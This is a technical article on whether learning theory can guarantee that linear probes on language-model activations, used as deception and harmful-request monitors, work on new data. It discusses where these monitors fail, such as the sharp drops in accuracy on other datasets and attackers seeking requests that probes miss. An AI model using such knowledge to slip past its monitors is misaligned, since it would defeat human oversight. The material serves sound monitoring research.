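# Generalisation guarantees for linear probes on language model activations

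## What a linear probe is and what a guarantee would have to say

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers fit to the internal activations of a neural network, without changing the network, to detect some property of the text it is processing, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is deceptive. Researchers first used probes to study what neural networks represent. Probes take little compute to run, and AI companies now also use them to monitor language models in public use. A monitor is useful only if it works on text that nobody has labelled yet. Learning theory, the mathematics of when a rule fitted to examples holds for new cases, has exact results about this for linear classifiers, but each result rests on assumptions that a probe may not meet.

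### How a probe is made

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. The number of entries in the vector is its dimension, d. The smallest model described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and d = 4,096. Suppose an engineer wants a probe that flags deceptive answers from a model of this size.

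She first needs labelled examples, and deception is hard to label. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, follow a method that avoids this problem. They take a plain fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and insert it as the model's answer twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The words of the answer are identical, so any difference in the activations over those words comes from the instruction. They drop the answer's last five tokens, so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out true, and average the activations of the remaining tokens into a single vector. About 200 facts give about 400 labelled vectors.

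Other teams read the activation at other token positions. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses only the last token of the answer, on the grounds that the model has by then committed to being honest or deceptive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define their basic linear probe as an average of per-token scores, which equals the score of the average activation because the score is linear.

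The engineer must also pick a layer. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that deception probes on Llama and Qwen models performed near chance in early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly towards the end. Past the early layers, the choice may matter less than what goes into the labelled data. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, varying the layer (among three), the facts, the tokens and the wording of the two instructions. The wording explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the layer explained 2.7%.

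The fitting itself is ordinary logistic regression. The probe gives an activation h the score w·h + b, where w is a vector of 4,096 weights and b a single number, so the engineer has 4,097 numbers to fit. Write y = +1 for a deceptive example and y = −1 for an honest one. The loss on one example is

log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))).

A score of 0 gives a loss of 0.69 whichever label is right. A score of 3 gives a loss of 0.05 if the example is deceptive and 3.05 if it is honest. Fitting the probe means searching for the w and b with the lowest average loss. That average is a convex function of w and b, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

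If some hyperplane divides the sample without error, doubling its w and b lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further, so no finite w and b minimise it. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, report that labelled activations are often nearly separable in this way. They add the usual penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which grows with the length of w and so ensures that a finite minimum exists. The engineer chooses the penalty strength λ by testing several values on examples she kept out of the fit.

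The result is a score for any new activation. She sets a threshold τ, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds τ.

### From diagnosis to monitoring

Belinkov's (2021) critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that earlier language systems assigned to words. The name came a year later from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked on image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. On ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, probe error on validation images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured, with almost no increases along the way. They also built a deliberately absurd 128-layer network with a connection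 that bypassed the first half. The network trained and its loss looked normal, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

If a probe used for measurement in research is off by a few points, a researcher loses an afternoon. Errors have different consequences at Google DeepMind, where work by Kramár and colleagues informed probes that screen for cyber-attack requests in the public versions of Gemini. A missed request may let an attack through, and a false alarm interrupts a legitimate user. Attackers will also look for requests that the probes miss.

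### Errors, samples and the form of a guarantee

The engineer cares about the true error, which is the probability that the probe mislabels an example drawn at random from the distribution of cases she has in mind. She cannot compute it because she does not have that distribution, but she can compute the training error, which is the share of the n training examples that the probe mislabels.

Training error and true error can be very far apart. The standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a simple example. Points fall uniformly in a square, and the correct label is 1 inside a smaller square with half the area and 0 elsewhere. A predictor stores every training point with its label, returns the stored label for those points, and returns 0 for everything else. Its training error is 0. Its true error is 1/2, because a new point almost surely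 differs from every stored one and so gets a 0, but half of the new points should get a 1.

Any guarantee needs an assumption that links the sample to the distribution, usually that the examples are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one fixed distribution. The engineer's 400 vectors come from 200 facts, two vectors per fact, so she has at best 200 independent pairs, not 400 independent draws. And if the facts came from a compiled list, the distribution they represent is "facts like the ones on this list", which differs considerably from the conversations her model will have with users.

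Suppose all the same that the i.i.d. assumption holds, and that she has a held-out set: m labelled examples that she used neither to fit the probe nor to choose it. Then a guarantee is easy to get. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, implies that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the held-out set,

true error ≤ held-out error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

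With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the added term is 0.039, so a probe with 2% held-out error has a true error of at most 5.9%. With m = 100 the term is 0.12. The term does not depend on the dimension of the activations.

The condition "nor to choose it" matters because picking the probe with the best score partly selects for luck. If the engineer fits a probe at each of 32 layers with each of four penalty strengths, scores all 128 on the same 1,000 examples and reports the best, a correct bound has to cover all 128 candidates at once. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(128/δ) and raises the term from 0.039 to 0.063. Alternatively, she can use some labels to choose the probe and others for the final measurement. Gao and colleagues split their data this way, with roughly 64% for fitting, 16% for choosing and 20% for the test.

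Labels are expensive, though, so it would be useful to bound the true error using the training sample itself. The guarantee would then have this form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, true error is at most training error plus a term B(n, δ) that shrinks as n grows. The probability applies to the draw of the sample, not to the finished probe. Some samples are unrepresentative, and δ limits how often one of them makes the inequality fail. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a closely related guarantee to plan the size of probing datasets. That guarantee compares the fitted probe's error with that of the best classifier of the same type instead of with the probe's own training error.

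B has to be larger than the term for a held-out set. A probe with a true error of 10% will label 50 fresh examples without a mistake about once in 200 tries, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. A perfect score on 50 examples is therefore good evidence for a probe fixed in advance. But if a fitting procedure searches a million such probes, about 5,000 can be expected to score perfectly by chance, and the procedure will return one of them. So B must depend on the richness of the set of classifiers the procedure could have returned. In the textbook's square, that set was so rich that training error carried no information.

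For linear classifiers the simplest measure of richness is the number of fitted weights, and the resulting term behaves roughly like √((d + 1)/n), leaving out constants and logarithms. The engineer has 4,097 fitted numbers and 400 examples, which gives 3.2. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 3.2 is true of every probe, good or bad. Such a bound is called vacuous. It is no evidence against the probe; it just excludes nothing. To bring the term down to 0.1 she would need about 410,000 examples, and the common probing datasets that Zhu and colleagues surveyed run from hundreds of examples to somewhat over 100,000. (With balanced labels a bound of 0.6 is not much use either, since a coin toss achieves 0.5.)

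### What a good score may support

Published results on probes mostly report AUROC instead of an error rate. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. A probe that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Belinkov notes that researchers have taken good probing performance as a sign of a representation's "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining these terms. Some have also taken it as a sign of how the model does its job. For a probe on a language model, it helps to separate five claims that might follow from a high score.

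1. The sample is linearly separable.
2. The probe works on new data of the same kind.
3. The probe works on data of another kind.
4. The probe's alarms keep to a stated rate.
5. The model itself uses the concept.

Separability is a property of a finite list of labelled vectors, so a computer can check it without probabilistic assumptions. It may mean very little, since with enough dimensions a hyperplane can separate even random labels.

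Statistical bounds address whether a probe works on new examples from the same distribution as its training data. Deception probes do this very well. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on separate parts of the same dataset, they got an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports 0.999 for the best layer of a small Gemma model, with a 95% interval from 0.998 to 1. That interval comes from resampling the examples of one dataset 10,000 times, so it measures how much the result depends on which of those examples happened to be in the test set and gives no information about other datasets.

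Probes can do much worse on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. Natarajan and colleagues also tested a probe trained on the simple facts on the same ten deception datasets, and its mean AUROC was 0.689. On one of them, in which a model under pressure contradicts facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe ranked honest answers above deceptive ones more often than not. Probes for harmful requests can drop just as sharply. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), one scores 99.6% on data of the kind it was trained on and 29.5% on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests.

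None of this contradicts a theorem, because the theorem assumes a single distribution. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lying and deception and found that many strongly tracked something that went along with truth in the training data, such as whether the answer obeyed its instructions. As long as the two go together, a probe for obedience is also an accurate probe for truth, and a bound on its error for that kind of data is correct.

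A guarantee about AUROC does not limit the alarm rate, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a monitor with a fixed threshold may then raise an alarm on nearly everything. An operator has to plan for the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases on which the monitor raises an alarm. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless answers produce 10,000 alarms. A guarantee about alarms therefore has to address both the threshold and the harmless traffic the operator used to set it.

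A probe's error rate cannot show whether the model uses the concept, no matter how many labelled examples it is measured on. Alain and Bengio trained probes on a digit-recognition network whose weights were still random, and the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers. The probes worked on new data even though the network had not yet learned to use anything.

Finding out what a model uses requires changing its activations and observing its behaviour. The results of such experiments are mixed. Belinkov describes one in which Giulianelli and colleagues nudged a language model's activations in the direction a probe indicated, which improved the model's subject-verb agreement on sentences designed to test it. In another, Elazar and colleagues repeatedly fitted linear probes for a grammatical property and projected out the directions they found. Removing properties that probes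 had read with high accuracy did not always affect the model's predictions much. Boxo and colleagues applied the same kind of repeated projection to deception and found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encoded it, depending on the model. With so many directions encoding the same property, the one a probe finds may not be one the model relies on.

A probe can work as a monitor even if the model never uses the direction that the probe reads. It is enough that the probe's scores keep separating deceptive answers from honest ones in deployment and that the number of alarms stays within the set limit.

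## When separating the training data is informative

Suppose the engineer fits her probe to the 400 labelled activations and finds a hyperplane with every deceptive example on one side and every honest one on the other. This separation alone is weak evidence that the model represents deception, because in 4,096 dimensions a hyperplane would practically always separate the same 400 vectors even if she had labelled them by tossing a coin.

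### Counting the labellings a hyperplane can separate

There are 2ᴺ ways to label N points with +1 or −1. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many of them a hyperplane through the origin can separate. He assumed that the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number is then

C(N, d) = 2 Σₖ₌₀^{d−1} binom(N − 1, k),

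wherever the points happen to lie.

The formula can be checked by hand for four points in the plane at angles of 20°, 60°, 100° and 140° from the horizontal axis. A line through the origin can split this sequence in at most one place, so with the labels written in order of angle, it can produce exactly those labellings in which the sign changes at most once. Two have no change (++++ and −−−−) and six have one (+++−, ++−−, +−−−, −−−+, −−++ and −+++). That makes 8 of the 16 possible labellings, and +−+− is one of those it cannot produce. The formula gives the same total, 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, where 2 × 1 counts the labellings with no change and 2 × 3 counts those with one.

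The proof is by induction, adding one point to a separable labelling of N points. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, tilting it slightly one way or the other gives the point either label, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise, the new point can take only one label. Requiring a hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so C(N, d − 1) of the labellings double. Hence C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), and Cover's formula follows from the starting values C(1, d) = C(N, 1) = 2.

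Dividing by 2ᴺ gives the share of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When d = 4,096, every labelling of up to 4,096 points is separable, because there are at most 4,095 tosses and so at most 4,095 heads. With 8,192 points, the share is the probability of at most 4,095 heads in 8,191 tosses, which is exactly 1/2 by symmetry. The number of heads has a standard deviation of only about 45, so the share drops abruptly around this point. It is about 98% at 8,000 points, about 1% at 8,400, and below 10⁻⁷⁰ at 10,000.

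The engineer's probe has the extra number b, so its hyperplane does not have to pass through the origin. Appending a 1 to every activation turns b into one more weight, so she should use 4,097 instead of 4,096, which moves the halfway point to 8,194.

Perfect separation of a few thousand activations from a model of this size is therefore no evidence of a concept. If the engineer relabelled her 400 vectors by whether each fact has an even number of letters, she would again find a separating hyperplane, though usually with a thinner margin. She can see the same effect by shuffling the labels and fitting again. Her deception probe may still work well on new data if its labels carry a real signal, but she has to test it on new data to find out.

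The rule of thumb that separation becomes informative once the sample size is about twice the dimension holds for roughly balanced labels. Cover's count includes all labellings, and nearly all labellings of a large sample are close to half positive and half negative. Monitors are used to detect rare events, and rare labels are much easier to separate by chance. Suppose 20,000 random activations in 4,096 dimensions have independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, and 20 of them are labelled positive at random. Let w be the sum of those 20 vectors. Each positive example then scores around 4,096 because it is part of the sum, while the other 19,980 scores scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 286. A threshold of 2,000 almost always separates the two groups, even though the sample is nearly five times as large as the dimension.

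### Rank counts, variance does not

Points drawn from a continuous distribution are in general position with probability 1. The condition fails if the activations lie exactly in a subspace with r dimensions, where r is smaller than d, and r then replaces d in the formula. If the engineer's 400 vectors lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, a hyperplane would separate coin-toss labels with probability below 10⁻²⁰, so a clean separation would be strong evidence that the labels are related to the activations.

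Activations lie close to low-dimensional subspaces. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied 11 models with between 768 and 5,120 dimensions and found that a small number of directions, often under 10% of the total, accounted for nearly all the variance. This does not mean that a probe on a 4,096-dimensional model has only about 400 dimensions to use, so separating a thousand points may still be uninformative.

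Exact separability depends on the rank of the data, not on how much the data vary in each direction. Saglam and colleagues found that the activations had some variance in every direction. If one direction varies a million times less than another, a classifier can give it a weight a million times larger. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*. They measure separability by the fewest points of one class that a half-space can contain if it contains every point of the other. They show that this number stays the same under any affine map that keeps distinct points distinct, such as one that stretches the low-variance directions until they vary as much as the others. Their experiments are on image models, but the theorem holds for any finite set of points.

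In practice, the penalty on ‖w‖² discourages very large weights, so a penalised probe relies less on low-variance directions than an exact separator can. Even so, linear probes can work well when most of the variance in the activations lies in a few directions. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found that variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models was concentrated in very few components, yet probe accuracy in those layers stayed high. The same layers also had a few very large activation entries, up to about 8,000 in one Qwen model, compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama model.

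### Control tasks

A held-out set rules out the coin-toss explanation, since no probe can predict coin tosses for new examples. But the same words appear in training and test sentences, so a probe can still score well on the test set by recognising each word and recalling its training label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorise in this way.

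One task in "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) is part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags. The control version assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn at the frequencies of the real tags, and uses that tag wherever the word occurs. If "dog" is assigned the tag for a past-tense verb, it has that tag in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with the control task, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The best accuracy it can reach is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

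Hewitt and Liang fitted linear probes and small neural networks to the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real task, all four probes scored within 0.3 points of each other. On the control task, the default network scored more than 20 points higher than the default linear probe, so its real score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's real score is imperfect evidence too, since it reached 71.2% on the control task's meaningless tags. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably help, and it lowered the selectivity of a network with two hidden layers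 from 4.2 to 3.4. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because words are easier to identify in it.

Each fact appears once with each label in the engineer's paired data, so a probe cannot predict the label from the fact alone. She would need a different control for the wording of her two instructions.

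Li and Subramani applied control tasks to 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. They probed for inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, and for the lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share. In English, linear probes predicted inflection with an accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 at nearly every depth, and selectivity across models and languages was 0.4 to 0.6. Accuracy for the lexeme was also high in early layers, at 0.8 to 1.0, but selectivity was close to zero. Li and Subramani attributed the high lexeme accuracy mostly to surface correlations. A simpler reason may be that the form of a word nearly always determines its lexeme. The control task also assigns labels by word form, so a probe that can identify the word can do well on both tasks. Inflection, by contrast, is shared by many words, so a probe can learn it from some words and apply it to others. As on ELMo, linear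 probes were more selective than small neural networks.

A control has to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by reading the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

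### Should a probe be simple?

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. But the idea behind them, that a good probe should be unable to learn much by itself, met a serious objection early on. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing should estimate how much information the representation R carries about the label T. That quantity is the mutual information I(T; R), and any probe q gives a lower bound on it:

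I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability it gives to the correct label. For a balanced yes-or-no label, H(T) is 1 bit. If a probe's cross-entropy is 0.3 bits, the representation carries at least 0.7 bits of information about the label. If a better probe reaches 0.1 bits, the lower bound rises to 0.9. The best probe therefore gives the most accurate estimate, however complex it is. On this view, asking whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a "false dichotomy".

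The inequality is correct, but it uses cross-entropy averaged over the true distribution, which can be high even when a probe separates the training data. A probe that separates 400 coin-toss labels can have a training loss near zero, but its cross-entropy on new examples will be at least 1 bit, so separating those labels proves nothing.

Pimentel and colleagues also identify a problem with their own measure, mutual information. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the label than the sentence does. If no two words in different contexts get the same vector, they contain exactly as much. Mutual information therefore cannot show what a model has achieved by processing the text. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a definition of "ease of extraction", which is what people who insist on simple probes care about.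 The engineer also needs information that is easy to extract, because she has only 400 labels.

Their alternative keeps the real labels and degrades the representation instead, for example by replacing each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word. The gain over this baseline is the information that context adds. For part-of-speech tags, BERT beat the baseline in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relation labels, BERT beat it in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%.

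*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control, over the labels and over the representation, are equivalent as long as the control is random. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) takes a third approach, replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorised labels take many bits to transmit, so this measure reflects how hard the labels are to extract, and it does not need the careful tuning that makes neural-network probes selective.

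Another difficulty is that a representation may itself help a probe learn random labels, which control tasks assume it cannot do. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. It tests a probe that prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier. The probe scored 74.48% on the part-of-speech control task, 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. The doubt about control tasks seems justified, because a representation that makes words easy to identify makes any labelling of words easier to learn. A high control score therefore partly reflects the representation.

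Much of this dispute does not matter to someone building a monitor. She needs to know whether the probe's accuracy depends on items that appear in both the training and the test data, which she can check with a well-chosen control. She does not need to know how much of the accuracy is due to the model and how much to the probe.

### Topics and emotions in language models

Saglam and colleagues also tested directly whether modern models separate high-level concepts. They took abstracts of scientific papers from six fields, with 14,560 to 20,000 per field, and recorded each model's activation at the last token. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they fitted a hard-margin support vector machine, a classifier whose hyperplane must separate the two classes without error. The table shows five of the 11 models at their best layer. The third column gives the sample size at which a hyperplane would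 separate half of all labellings.

| Model | Dimension d | 2(d + 1) | Pairs separated | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 1,538 | 0 of 15 | 96.68% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 3,202 | 8 of 15 | 98.70% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 4,610 | 13 of 15 | 99.70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 8,194 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3 24B | 5,120 | 10,242 | 15 of 15 | 100% |

The samples here are large enough to rule out the trivial explanation that almost any labelling would be separable. The smallest pair has 31,324 abstracts, three times the number at which coin-toss labels would be separable half the time in the widest model, and the two classes are of similar size. The probability that coin-toss labels would be separable is below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, so shuffled control labels would add nothing. Saglam and colleagues dropped economics and quantitative finance, which had fewer than 4,000 abstracts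 each, because such small sets become "trivially linearly separable". Cover's theorem applies to the total over both classes, but even when these two fields are compared with each other, there are fewer than 8,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, which are nearly always separable.

However, these accuracies were measured on the same abstracts used for the fit. Saglam and colleagues attribute the better separation in larger models to their higher-dimensional spaces, which can capture more complex semantic structure. Extra dimensions also make it easier to fit the last few difficult abstracts, regardless of their content. GPT-J (2021) and Mistral 7B (2023) both have 4,096 dimensions, and both separated 14 of the 15 pairs. Held-out accuracy would show how much of the improvement from 96.68% to 100% carries over to new abstracts.

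A real signal can also be shallow, since fields differ in vocabulary. Saglam and colleagues checked this on two models by masking rare words. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable once they masked 10% of the words by their frequency measure, but most other pairs remained highly separable up to 50 or 60%. They also gave models the same questions with and without a one-sentence instruction to think step by step, and the two versions were separable even more often than the fields were. Each set had at least 8,792 questions, with two versions of each, so chance again doesn't explain the separation. But the prompts themselves differed, so the result shows only that the activation at the last token keeps a trace of a sentence some way earlier in the prompt.

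Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, trained linear probes to distinguish prompts about positive emotions, such as one about getting a message from a crush, from prompts about negative ones, such as one about being stood up. They tested the probes on emotions that did not occur in the training data. This test rules out chance separation, however few prompts they used, because a hyperplane fitted to random labels would be right about half the time on new prompts. It also serves the purpose of a control task, because a probe that had memorised a label for each emotion would have no label for an unfamiliar one.

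Test accuracy was clearly higher in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions, and Teo and colleagues conclude that abstract concepts need a large activation space to be linearly represented. The held-out test supports the claim that the wider models represent emotion linearly, but it is weaker evidence that width is the reason, since wider models usually also have more parameters and better training. Teo and colleagues made one comparison within the same models, inserting a projection to fewer dimensions and fine-tuning the result. Probes for harmful prompts then became less accurate on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 1.1 7B, and slightly less accurate on Qwen2 7B. But the fine-tuning also changed the models, so the drop may not come from the lost dimensions alone.

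## Bounds from dimension, norm and margin

The simplest bounds on the true error add a term to the training error that depends on how many probes the fitting procedure could have returned. These bounds are vacuous with thousands of dimensions and a realistic number of labels. Bounds based on the margin do not involve the dimension and can be much smaller, but only if the two classes are far apart relative to the norm of the activations. Even then, a modest held-out set usually gives a tighter guarantee.

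### Counting the possible probes

Suppose first that the engineer chooses her probe from a finite list F of classifiers. For any single classifier on the list, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its training error and true error differ by more than ε to 2exp(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one classifier on the list is at most |F| times as large. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier on the list satisfies

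|true error − training error| ≤ √(ln(2|F|/δ) / 2n).

Zhu and colleagues use this bound to compare the fitted probe with the best classifier on the list. They apply the inequality once to each, which doubles the term to √(2 ln(2|F|/δ)/n).

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a linear probe comes from a finite set F. In their preprint, Zhu and colleagues assume D + 1 weights of 32 bits each and give the set's size, |F|, as 2³² × (D + 1). With D = 4,096, n = 65,536 and δ = 10⁻⁸, they get a bound of 0.039, and they calculate that 40,000 examples are enough for a bound of 0.05.

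The count is wrong because it multiplies the number of possible values per weight by the number of weights. Two weights with four possible values each have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, not 4 × 2 = 8. The correct size of the list is 2^(32(D + 1)), which raises ln|F| from about 30 to about 90,900. The bound becomes 1.67, which is vacuous, and a bound of 0.05 requires about 73 million examples.

This weakens the paper's practical advice less than one might expect, because simulations support the recommended sample sizes even though the theorem doesn't. Zhu and colleagues simulated how often a statistical test would detect the difference between two probing set-ups. In one case they compared BERT with a copy damaged by further training on scrambled sentences. Their formula recommended about 22,000 training examples based on a small pilot, but about 1,000 (with 256 more for testing) were enough in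 the simulations. The corrected formula would require nearly 8 million.

The finite-list bound also depends on how many bits are used to store each weight. Rounding the weights from 32 bits to 16 halves ln|F|, even though this barely changes what a probe does. With one-bit weights, each either +1 or −1, the corrected bound would drop from 1.67 to 0.30.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis avoided this problem in 1971 by counting labellings instead of weights. Two hyperplanes that label all n training points identically have the same training error, so there is no need to count them separately. Write Π(n) for the largest number of labellings that hyperplanes can produce on any n points. This is the number that Cover's formula gives for points in general position. Lecture slides from ISTA, a research institute in Austria, state the resulting bound as

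true error ≤ training error + √(2 ln Π(n) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The VC dimension is the largest n for which every labelling is possible, which is d + 1 = 4,097 for the engineer's probe. Up to that sample size, Π(n) = 2ⁿ and the middle term stays at √(2 ln 2), or 1.18. At n = 10,000 it is still 1.16. Many textbooks print an older form, √((8/n) ln(4Π(2n)/δ)), which gives about 2.9 at the same sample size with the usual estimate of Π. Both values exceed 1, so both bounds are vacuous. Even with the tighter form, she would need about 7 million examples to bring the added terms down to 0.1, far more than the 410,000 given by the rough formula √((d + 1)/n).

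### Replacing the dimension with the margin

The VC bound covers all hyperplanes, including those that pass very close to the training points. If the probe's hyperplane is at least a distance γ from most of those points, we can instead use a bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well hyperplanes can fit labels chosen by coin toss.

Assign each training activation hᵢ a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity is the average, over these coin tosses, of the largest value of

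(1/n) Σ σᵢ (w·hᵢ)

that any w of length 1 can reach. It is large if some direction w nearly always agrees with the random signs. The best w points in the direction of the vector Σ σᵢhᵢ, so the largest value is the length of that vector divided by n. Squaring the length gives the sum of all ‖hᵢ‖², plus cross terms of the form σᵢσⱼ(hᵢ·hⱼ). Since σᵢ and σⱼ agree as often as they differ, the cross terms average to zero. The average squared length is therefore at most nR², where R is the largest norm, and the complexity is at most √(nR²)/n = R/√n.

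To get from distances to errors, give each example a cost. The cost is 1 if the example lies on the wrong side of the hyperplane, 0 if it lies on the right side at a distance of γ or more, and in between it falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. This line has slope 1/γ, so a small change in distance changes the cost by at most 1/γ times as much, and a standard lemma shows that the complexity of the costs is at most R/(γ√n). A general theorem then bounds the expected cost by the average cost on the sample, plus twice the complexity, plus the familiar term for δ. The true error is at most the expected cost, and the average cost on the sample is at most the share of points with a margin below γ. Putting these together,

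true error ≤ share of training points with margin below γ + 2(R/γ)/√n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The probe does not have to separate the data. If 2% of the training points lie on the wrong side of the boundary or closer to it than γ, the first term is 0.02. Increasing γ makes the second term smaller but usually makes the first one larger.

R has to cover every activation that could occur, not only those in the sample. If the engineer uses the sample's own R, the last term becomes 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n), which is 0.041 at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 instead of 0.012. She also has to fix γ in advance, or list candidate values in advance and split δ among them. With 100 candidates, the split raises the original last term from 0.012 to 0.019. The derivation is for a hyperplane through the origin, but she can allow for b by treating it as the weight of an extra entry of size R, which at most doubles R/γ.

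The dimension d does not appear in the derivation, because a sum of n vectors with random signs, each of length at most R, has a typical length of at most R√n in any dimension. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) describes and improves a proof by Grønlund and colleagues (2020) that avoids dependence on d in another way. The proof multiplies all the vectors, including w, by a random matrix with k rows, then rounds the resulting k-dimensional version of w to a point on a grid. With high probability, neither step changes a point's distance from the hyperplane by more than a fraction of γ, so a point with margin γ usually stays on the correct side. The grid has about exp(ck) points for some constant c, so the problem is again one about a finite list. The number k has to grow with (R/γ)² times a logarithm, but not with d, so a wider margin allows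 a rougher description of w and a shorter list.

For a separable sample of 10,000 activations with R/γ = 10, the second term is 2 × 10/100 = 0.2, and the true error is at most 21% with 95% confidence. With R/γ = 50, the second term is 1 and the bound is vacuous. The term falls to 0.1 once n reaches 400(R/γ)², which is 40,000 examples for R/γ = 10 and a million for R/γ = 50.

### Counting mistakes

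For separable data, an older argument gives much smaller numbers. It starts from the perceptron, a method for fitting a linear classifier that Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958. The perceptron starts with w = 0 and goes through the examples one at a time, adding yh to w only when it mislabels an example. In 1962 Albert Novikoff proved that the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes on any sequence of examples that some hyperplane separates with margin γ.

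*Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives a short proof that bounds the length of w after M mistakes from below and above. Let v be the unit vector that separates the data with margin γ. Each mistake adds a vector yh to w with v·(yh) ≥ γ, so after M mistakes w has length at least Mγ. But the perceptron only adds yh when w·(yh) ≤ 0, so each addition raises the squared length of w by at most R², and w has length at most R√M. Hence Mγ ≤ R√M, and M ≤ (R/γ)². If R/γ = 10, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, regardless of the number of examples or dimensions.

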